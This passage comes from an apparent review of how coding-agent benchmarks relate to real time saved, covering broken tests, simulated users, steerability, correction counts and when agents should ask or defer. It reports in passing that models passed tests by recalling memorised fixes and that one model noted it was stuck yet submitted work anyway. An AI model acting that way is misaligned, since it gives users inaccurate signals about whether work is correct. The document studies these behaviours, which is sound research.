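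OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated process with human supervision identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Many had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. But some had tests that an incomplete solution could pass, which the engineers marked as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

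METR's estimate of wrongly rejected work was much lower. When its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests, they found valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full set. METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample, and they came from weaker models on average, which probably made more real mistakes. A maintainer could also have good reasons to refuse a patch that an unfair test had rejected.

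An unfair failure gives the person using the agent a finished draft, though the benchmark counts it as worthless. In the worked example where she redoes failed drafts from scratch, suppose a quarter of those drafts were correct and she could tell this from her usual 15-minute check. Her average time would fall from 97 to 79 minutes, and uplift would rise from 1.24 to 1.52.

We can't simply add this correction to published scores, because models may have seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a required parameter remembered from the software's release notes. A model that passes an unfair test this way is relying on memory, which would be of little help to someone working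 on new code.

### Trying the agent first, then redoing the failures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses acceptance rates to estimate how much time a model saves. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied the tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation compared each AI deliverable with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and said which was better. The model's win rate, w, is the share of comparisons it won.

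The method assumes that an expert gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time and H the time to do the task by hand. On the 220 tasks in the public set, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 won 39.0% of comparisons and took about 4.5 minutes per task, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.12.

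Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt has the same chance w of being good enough, she needs 1/w attempts on average, and the expected time is (M + R)/w. The table compares both strategies with the naive prediction, using w as the pass rate.

| Model | Win rate | Naive prediction | Try once, then redo | Keep trying |
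|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.41 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.64 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

All four speed-ups from a single attempt are below the naive prediction because review takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand. No expert in the study worked this way, so the speed-ups are projections from separately measured parts. They also leave out the time needed to specify the task, since each GDPval prompt already contains the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5's results got worse.

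The "keep trying" column could be wrong in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a person would improve her instructions after each failure and review later attempts faster. But if a model fails a task once, the task is probably one of the harder ones for it, so it is more likely to fail again. An average win rate doesn't account for this.

The formula gives a losing draft no value, which the paper's own data suggest is too pessimistic. Experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and 23% disagreed with the original verdict. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were for drafts that were acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work and spent an hour improving each acceptable draft, the speed-up would be about 2.0 instead of 1.12, which is above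 the naive prediction of 1.64. The hour is an invented figure, but improving each draft would have to take more than two hours before the speed-up fell to 1.64.

About 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, or roughly one task in 55 overall. The formula treats these like any other failure, on the assumption that the review catches them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

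### A wrong research result that looks finished

The value of a partial draft depends on which part is wrong and whether the researcher can tell. In the SharpZO example, the agent trained on too many images per class. Once the researcher notices, she can change one setting and repeat the run. She has to wait for the new results, but most of the agent's work is still useful.

If she doesn't notice, she gets an accuracy figure she can put in a table. A figure close to 79.42% would look like a successful reproduction and give her less reason to read the log. A crash would have been less convenient but safer. In ordinary software, someone may eventually run into a bug and report it, but a wrong number in a comparison can stay in a paper for years.

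We can add this risk to the worked example. Take the most favourable row, where failed drafts need 60 minutes of repair, and suppose her check misses one failed draft in ten. She doesn't repair the ones she misses, so her average time falls from 61 minutes to 57.4 and her measured uplift rises from 1.97 to 2.09. But 6% of her results are now wrong. If each wrong result later wastes 20 hours of work built on a false figure, that adds 72 minutes per task, and the true uplift is 0.93. An experiment that stopped the clock when she accepted the draft would still report 2.09, because it would leave out the wasted work.

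Checking for longer is one remedy, but a well-chosen check may take less time. FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail. The equivalent in machine learning is to turn off the method under study and see whether the improvement disappears. This would expose an improvement that came from somewhere else, such as leaked test data, though it could miss a mistake that affects only runs with the method turned on.

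False negatives are harder to catch. If the agent implements a new idea with a bug and the accuracy doesn't improve, the researcher may conclude that the idea doesn't work and move on. She doesn't publish a wrong number, so readers have nothing to challenge. The draft seems to have saved her several days, but she loses whatever the idea would have been worth.

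## Taking corrections from a person

When the researcher notices that the agent has trained on too many images per class, she can change the setting herself or tell the agent to change it. Telling the agent takes one sentence, but it saves her time only if the agent is steerable, meaning that it changes course as she intended.

Steerability differs from following a first instruction because a correction arrives when some work is already done, and the agent has to figure out which parts it affects. If the user says to use 16 images per class, the old accuracy figure no longer applies, but the installed packages and the downloaded dataset are still usable. The agent also has to keep following the correction. Dong and colleagues found engineers writing standing rules that told the agent to record its mistakes and avoid repeating them.

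Taking a correction from a person also differs from recovering after a tool error, which the agent can notice on its own. Training on too many images doesn't cause a crash, so the agent may never notice the mistake unless somebody objects.

Being steerable is different from agreeing with the user, because the user can be wrong. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, gives the example of an export that shows every date one day early because the software converts the timezone twice. A simulated user insists that the timezone is fine and blames the template. The user wants correct dates, so a steerable agent fixes the timezone conversion and explains why it left the template alone. An agent that rewrote the template would obey the user but leave the dates wrong.

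### Measuring the response to a correction

Wang and colleagues define steerability as the similarity between the course an agent takes after an intervention and the course the person intended, averaged over many interventions:

S(H, C) = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here H is the person, C is the coding agent, τ′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after the intervention, and τ* is the sequence the person had in mind. The function sim scores how alike the two sequences are, and E is the average over interventions and the times people make them.

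The definition does not specify sim. One simple choice is the number of actions that appear in both sequences divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the researcher asks for 16 images per class and intends four actions: change the sample size, retrain, evaluate and report.

| What the agent does | In both sequences | In either sequence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
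| All four, and also changes the learning rate | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Retrains, evaluates and reports with the old sample size | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

An agent that responded once in each of these ways would have a steerability of 0.85. But the agent in the last row gets 0.75 even though it ignored the only thing she asked for. A useful version of sim would have to give more weight to the actions that matter, and somebody would have to judge which ones those are.

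Someone also has to write down the intended course for every intervention, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no open dataset of human interventions is large enough for this. Existing benchmarks measure things that are easier to count, such as whether the final code works or how many corrections the user made.

### Many tool calls, one human message

*SWE-Together*, a benchmark paper from Meta (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two senses in which benchmark papers use "multi-turn". In the first, the agent interacts repeatedly with its software environment, opening a file, editing it, running the tests, reading the result and trying again. In the second, the agent exchanges turns with a person, whose request changes along the way.

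A test can run for many turns with only one human message. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 75 coding tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the complete instructions at the start, it averaged 109 steps per task with no further human input. An agent could do very well on such tasks without ever having to abandon an approach because a person objected to it.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

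One inexpensive way to bring a person back into a test is to take an existing benchmark and hold back part of each task. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting instructions into small pieces. One of their problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. A language model playing the user then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must then correct this to five.

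Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from 90% when the instructions were complete to 65% when they came in pieces. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new facts contradicted it. To rule out the rewording as the cause of the drop, they also tested the models with all the pieces in a single message.

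This experiment comes close to testing corrections, but the simulated user only adds facts and never tells the model that its answer is wrong. Saying so bluntly might work better. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact eventually and never strayed from the subject.

Researchers do not fully agree on the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability and fail because they misread what the user wants. It reports that a method designed around this explanation recovers much of the lost performance. If this is right, developers could fix the problem without a more capable model. Until they do, users spend the same time repeating themselves whichever explanation is correct.

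*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to three existing code benchmarks. The researchers obscured part of each task so that the model had to work with a simulated user to get it right, and varied the form of the user's feedback to study which kinds the models could act on.

Both of these 2025 studies used models that are now well out of date. Laban and Hayashi, for example, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raghavendra and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, made the same kind of comparison in June 2026 with newer models and much larger tasks. Their simulated user begins with a short, vague request and introduces the remaining requirements one at a time. It can search the agent's files and read the agent's changes. The same tests grade the final code in both conditions.

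| Model | Complete instructions | Instructions in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

For Opus 4.8, the naive prediction of uplift falls from 2.03 to 1.36. Someone who works out her requirements as she goes should therefore expect less from an agent than its ordinary score implies. She could instead write them all down beforehand, but that also takes time.

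The ranking also changed a little. Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of the five models when it got complete instructions and third when it got them in pieces. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user had mentioned everything.

Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model label the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs and another third for requirements the agent had been given earlier but never carried out. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user had failed to mention, so the benchmark counted some of the simulator's mistakes against the agents.

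The simulated user imitates a demanding senior developer who writes briefly and objects to details. With this user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. In the same experiment, both solved 29.3% when Raghavendra and colleagues substituted a neutral user who gives requirements on request. So most of the fall from about 50% happens even with the neutral user. The effect of the user's manner is uncertain, because GPT-5.5's difference of four percentage points is only three tasks out of 75.

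### SWE-Together and its correction count

Splitting up a benchmark task gives experimenters control, but they invent the order in which the requirements appear. SWE-Together starts from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Wu and colleagues at Meta collected 11,260 recorded sessions from four public sources and turned 109 of them into tasks. They kept sessions with several genuine user messages, an identifiable public repository and a result they could check locally. They dropped sessions where the person had written most of the final code.

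An evaluation can't simply replay a recorded user's messages to a new agent, because that agent will make different mistakes. A complaint about a broken button makes no sense if the button works. A language model therefore plays the user and decides after each of the agent's turns whether to speak. It bases each decision on a fixed analysis of what the original user wanted and what prompted each of her messages, a summary of what the new agent has just done, and a memory of its own earlier decisions. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something outside the code. By default it stays silent.

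Each of seven models attempted every task twice. A judging model marked the final code against a fixed list of goals for the task, and an attempt passed if it earned at least 0.85 out of 1. Another model labelled the simulated user's messages. An explicit correction says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge only hints at this, for example through a sceptical question. The correction count for an attempt is

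corrections + 0.2 × nudges

so five nudges weigh as much as one explicit correction. New requests, neutral questions and approval count for nothing.

| Model | Pass rate | Correction count per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

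The pass rates look low partly because the marking is strict. When the original session had left a usable code change, that change passed only 78% of the time. About a third of the goals those changes missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which no finished code could have met.

Across the seven models, those with higher pass rates tended to have fewer corrections (the correlation is −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Wu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that stronger agents need less human pushback.

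### What the correlation can support

The correlation of −0.92 comes from only seven models, so by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere between about −0.55 and −0.99. That range assumes the models are unrelated, but two are from Anthropic and two are successive versions of GLM. Without MiniMax-2.7, the weakest model, the correlation in the published figures weakens to −0.81. Among the four models in the middle of the table, the two with the lower pass rates needed slightly fewer corrections.

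The direction is still believable, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives the user less to object to. But both numbers come from the same interactive sessions. The pass rate is measured after the user has made her corrections, so we can't tell from the correlation whether a score from an autonomous evaluation would predict how many corrections a model needs.

The number of corrections also doesn't measure steerability. Suppose a user points out an average of e mistakes per task, and each correction has a probability r of fixing the mistake. If she repeats each correction until it works, she makes an average of e/r corrections per task. An agent that makes one mistake and has to be told twice needs as many corrections as an agent that makes two mistakes and fixes each one the first time it's told. The second agent is more steerable, even though it makes more mistakes.

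Whether the agent is worth using can depend on r. The earlier 120-minute task required 25 minutes of instructing, waiting and checking. Suppose the first draft has two mistakes, and each correction takes 10 minutes, including waiting and rechecking.

| Chance that a correction works | Average corrections | Total minutes | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 45 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 65 | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 125 | 0.96 |

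An autonomous evaluation would record a failure in all three rows. If the user threw the draft away and did the task by hand, as in the naive prediction, she would spend 145 minutes in total, for an uplift of 0.83.

The correction count also treats a request to rename a variable the same as a rejection of the whole design, though the rejection may undo an hour of work. To compare how models respond to correction, experimenters would have to give every model the same flawed draft and the same correction, then record what it fixed and what it broke. SWE-Together lets each agent make its own mistakes, which is more realistic but means the agents receive different corrections.

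The simulated user in SWE-Together can't interrupt a turn, edit a file or look at a screen, which rules out some of the most useful interventions. If an agent takes the wrong approach, the user has to wait until the turn ends to say so.

### Scores that change with the number of messages

UserSWE, published in October 2026, gives some indication of how well the newest agents use feedback, because it runs the tests after every turn. Of its 72 bug-fixing tasks, 50 contain one bug and allow up to five turns, and 22 contain two linked bugs and allow up to eight. The table shows the published percentages for the four leading agents, converted to numbers of tasks.

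| Agent | Solved after one turn | Solved by the eighth turn | Later solved, out of those unsolved after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 55 | 32 of 49 (65%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 58 | 40 of 54 (74%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 58 | 45 of 59 (76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 59 | 50 of 63 (79%) |

Fable 5.1 also led on a separate set of 42 ordinary single-message tasks, solving 78.6% to Astra's 61.9%. Someone choosing between the two from those scores would pick Fable 5.1, but by the eighth turn of UserSWE it ranked last of the four. This looks like ranking bias, though only four tasks separated first from last at the end, and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt some tasks, which count as failures.

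The last column measures steerability more closely than the overall scores do, but it doesn't compare the two models fairly. Fable 5.1 had already solved many of the easier tasks in its first turn, so its remaining tasks were probably harder than Astra's. Many of the user's messages also describe a symptom or answer a question without correcting anything.

UserSWE varies how the simulated user talks, following patterns in 13,530 real sessions from a commercial coding assistant. In 53% of those sessions, the developer opened with a clear symptom and no theory about the cause. Only 19% opened with both a clear symptom and a correct theory, and fewer than 1% of all sessions continued that way for five turns on the same problem. On the 50 tasks with one bug, Wu and colleagues at Tencent compared this realistic user with an ideal one who is always clear and right. They scored a fix on the first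 turn as 1, with less for each extra turn and 0 for a failure. Astra scored 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the realistic one. Opus 5 hardly changed, from 0.688 to 0.668, and Kimi K3 did slightly better with the realistic user. Because the realistic user is sometimes vague and sometimes wrong, we can't tell from these scores how much a model struggles with vagueness and how much it goes along with bad advice.

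### How often people push back

Simulated users are useful only if they resemble real ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions by 589 people working on public projects. By September 2026 the dataset had more than 229,000 human prompts and about 2 million tool calls, nearly nine per prompt.

In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when it wrote only some of it. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

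The "correction" label also covers users who change their minds, so the 46% rate doesn't mean that the agent makes a mistake every other turn. The labelling instructions give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example. A small language model did the labelling. When it had to decide only whether a prompt was pushback, it agreed with human experts on 79 of 100 prompts, so the true rate could be well above or below 46%. For comparison, two human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

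The sample is also unusual because the developers chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. If someone gives up on an agent and discards everything it did, the session never reaches the dataset. That would make the agents look more successful than they are and might hide the worst failures to take a correction.

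People can push back often and still get good results. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Many people seem to use corrections as a normal way to specify what they want, letting the agent produce something and then objecting to the parts they don't like. An autonomous evaluation stops at the first draft, before much of this correction happens.

People often interrupt Claude Code after reading its plan, before it has changed any code. The signal that it has finished planning and is ready to start makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last tool call in 14.7% of the interrupted turns. This fits the argument by Wang and colleagues that a steerable agent should show its main decisions while a person can still easily change them. A correction that takes one sentence at the planning stage would also waste a training run if it came after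 the run.

### Where simulated users differ from people

Language models prompted to act as users tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agents more generously. An agent that ignores objections could look better with simulated users than with real ones, because simulated users would object less often.

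The error doesn't always favour the agent, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with these people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Several gaps between leading agents in SWE-Together and UserSWE are smaller than that, although those benchmarks restrict their simulated users much more tightly.

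Wu and colleagues at Meta checked their simulator against people by having four annotators read pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and pick the real one. The annotators chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the messages read naturally, but it doesn't show that the simulator speaks up as often as a person would or gives up as easily. By the benchmark's own measure, the simulated user conveyed a little under three quarters of what the original users had asked for. Some of the missing requests may have become unnecessary because the new agent had already done the work. The proportion conveyed was similar for all seven models, so the missing requests should affect comparisons between models less than they affect the pass rates.

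Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary software. RECODE-H, a 2025 benchmark by Miao and colleagues, tests agents on research code with interactive feedback, but the feedback doesn't come from recorded sessions with real researchers. Corrections in machine learning research may also be fewer and take more time than in ordinary programming, because a mistake in the setup can take hours of training to show. A researcher who spots one six hours into a run needs an agent she can stop and redirect without losing the parts that were right. A benchmark can't test this if its simulated user has to wait for the end of each turn.

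## Asking, deferring and handing back control

An AI defers when it chooses to ask a person, or to hand a decision back to her, instead of acting. She can only correct mistakes she has noticed, and the AI often has the first chance to notice them because it reads the files and logs before she does. It can then consult her before doing any damage.

An agent reproducing SharpZO's 79.42% result could ask a clarifying question at the start, such as whether the researcher wants one training run or an average over several. It could check with her at a decision point, for example before using six hours of computing time on one of two plausible learning rates. It could escalate when it is stuck, perhaps because the dataset needs a password that only she has. Or it could hand the task back and explain why it doesn't expect to succeed. A needless handback is much worse for her than a needless question,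 because she has to do all the work herself.

Engineers want agents to ask questions, but not about everything. Some of the rule files that Dong and colleagues analysed included instructions to resolve ambiguity from context rather than ask. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill through research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

### Weighing a question against a guess

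Research on this choice is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user.

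Let g be the probability that she wants an appointment, and suppose that filling one in scores 10 points if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't. Asking first avoids an unwanted appointment but loses q points for the interruption.

- Act: 10g − 10(1 − g)
- Ask: 10g − q
- Do nothing: 0

If q is 2, the program should do nothing when g is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the interruption is worse and q is 5, both thresholds move to 0.5 and asking is never the best option. Horvitz also timed how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, so that LookOut could delay its offer until they were likely to be ready.

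An agent with an assigned task usually has to choose between asking and guessing. If a question takes q minutes of the researcher's time and a wrong guess wastes L minutes, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is greater than q/L. This threshold is about 8% for a five-minute question and a mistake that wastes an hour, but 50% if she could undo the mistake in ten minutes. So the agent has to estimate how much of her time a mistake would waste as well as how likely it is.

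### Learning to defer

In 2018, David Madras and colleagues studied how a model could learn to leave some decisions to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed the theory for single judgments, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. For each case x with true answer y, a classifier h gives the answer h(x). A second function, r, decides who answers. If r(x) = 0, the classifier's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1, a human expert gives the answer m. Training tries to minimize a joint loss over the model and the person:

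L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}]

Here ℓ is the loss from the classifier's answer and ℓₑ the loss from the expert's. The term 1{...} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the loss from whichever of them answered it. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and consulting the expert adds no loss, L is the error rate of the pair.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is then to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that particular case. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because a person who is less accurate overall may still be more accurate on certain inputs. If consulting the person carries a penalty c(x), the AI should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c(x).

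If a classifier can't do well on every case, it should be trained together with the rule that decides when to defer to an expert. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, a simple classifier can't fit two groups of cases at once, but the expert gets every case in the larger group right. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and does poorly on both, while one trained jointly with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

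The following invented figures show how deferral can reverse a ranking. Two thirds of the cases are routine and one third are unusual.

| Who answers | Routine cases | Unusual cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| First AI alone | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Second AI alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| First AI on routine cases, person on unusual ones | 95% | 70% | 86.7% |

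The first AI and the person together reach 86.7%, while the second AI gains nothing from deferring because it is better than the person on both kinds of case. An autonomous evaluation would still put the second AI ahead by four points, which is an example of ranking bias.

The result depends on how well the first AI recognizes the unusual cases. If it hands over a share s of them, and a share f of the routine ones by mistake, the pair's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.067s − 0.167f. An AI that hands over 80% of the unusual cases and 10% of the routine ones reaches 83.7%, slightly below the second AI alone. Handing over cases at random makes the pair less accurate than the first AI alone. The person also spends time on every case she receives, so the most accurate arrangement might not be the fastest.

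Handing back a whole task requires even better judgment. In the earlier example with 120-minute tasks, the agent passes 40% of them and the person redoes the rest from scratch, so she spends an average of 97 minutes per task across all of them. Suppose the agent hands back every task it would fail as soon as it has read her instructions. She no longer waits for useless drafts or checks them, so her average falls to 85 minutes and uplift rises from 1.24 to 1.41, although the pass rate is still 40%. But each correct handback saves her only 20 minutes, while handing back a task the agent could have finished adds 100. The agent should therefore hand a task back only when its chance of success is below one in six, and that threshold is lower if its failed drafts are partly useful.

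### Where the theory doesn't fit long tasks

Mozannar and Sontag assume the cases are independent, but in a long task, early choices affect everything that follows. If the agent picks the wrong version of a dataset in the first hour, all its later results contain the error, so a question at that point can improve far more than one decision.

The basic rule also assumes that consulting the expert takes none of her time and that she is always available. A penalty for each consultation can account for her time, but not for her absence. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem mathematically, with agents sharing a person who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it or ask her. Once the agent has no other work to do, the best choice depends on how many searches have already failed.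 An agent with other work left may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for her answer. Giving agents more work they can do alone can therefore increase the demand on the person.

Learning the rule requires examples of the expert's decisions, but a researcher rarely has a record of how often she was right about similar choices. Her accuracy also depends on what the agent tells her. If it asks her about a learning rate six hours into a run she hasn't followed, she may be guessing too.

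Another reason the theory fits clarifying questions badly is that it treats the person as a second predictor, who may be right or wrong. When the agent asks whether she wants one run or an average of five, she decides what the right answer is. She can reply in a few words and leave the work to the agent, so a good question may save much more time than handing over a case does.

### Tests with nobody to ask

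Nobody answers questions in an unattended test, so even a poor guess scores better than asking. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. But if a person would lose an hour to a wrong guess, the same guess wastes 48 minutes of their time on average, compared with five minutes for a question.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that ordinary benchmarks encourage silent guessing, because a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer the agent confirmed. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize pass-or-fail scoring for reducing everything about communication to a single bit.

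Autonomous evaluations could predict too much or too little uplift. Most benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, so their scores overstate how well an agent that never asks questions will handle a vague request. A test that leaves out details but provides nobody to ask understates how well an agent would do if it could have asked the right question.

### Software tasks with missing details

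*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of asking questions. A language model rewrote the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified as vague summaries. Agents received the full problem, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who knew the full problem and which files needed changes. The prompt in the last setting required agents to ask questions, because they almost never asked otherwise.

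Asking helped all six models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full problems, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. But asking didn't make the agents quicker. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

In a second experiment, the agents decided whether to ask questions. Half the tasks were vague and half were fully specified, and some prompts encouraged questions more than others.

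| Model | Prompt | Vague tasks where it didn't ask | Complete tasks where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | May ask if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that nothing is missing | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that nothing is missing | 9% | 95% |
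| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three prompts | 100% | 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder and Sonnet 4 perform comparably on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, according to Vijayvargiya and colleagues. Someone choosing between them from those scores would not know that one of them never asks questions unless forced to.

The even split between vague and complete tasks may also make needless questions look rarer than they are in real work. When Sonnet 3.5 was told to check for missing information, about 79% of the tasks on which it asked were vague. If only one task in ten were vague, the same error rates would lower that share to about 30%, and the model would mostly be interrupting people who had already explained the task properly.

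Models also differed in what they asked. The Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions on average, mostly about behaviour they couldn't work out from the code. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked roughly six questions straight away, including some it could have answered from the code. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

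These models are now old. The summaries left out more error messages and code snippets than people's own vague reports tend to, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions only in the first three turns.

### Gaps that appear during the work

People often don't discover what is missing from a request until they start working on it. To build HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI added such gaps to 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve. Half the tasks are in software engineering and half involve writing database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", which are missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions that the agent can't resolve without help. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

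The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information only if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

The table shows how often a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
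|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

Most blockers could not be identified from the initial request. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A test that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss much of the model's ability to ask about blockers.

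Models that recognized a problem didn't always ask about it, either. A language model sorted the failures by type, and in 45% of the ones it classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a mistaken belief without noticing that anything was missing.

Newer models do much better. The top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was 27.67% in June 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, presumably by the same measure. Since agents can hardly pass these tasks without asking, the newer models are probably better at finding gaps and asking about them, although 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers may have trained on them. The scores don't measure how many needless questions the models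 asked.

An easier kind of test describes a proposed action and asks the model whether the agent should check with the user first. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared such judgments with behaviour across 156 invented scenarios and found that every model, when acting, checked with the user less often than its own judgments called for.

### Training models to ask

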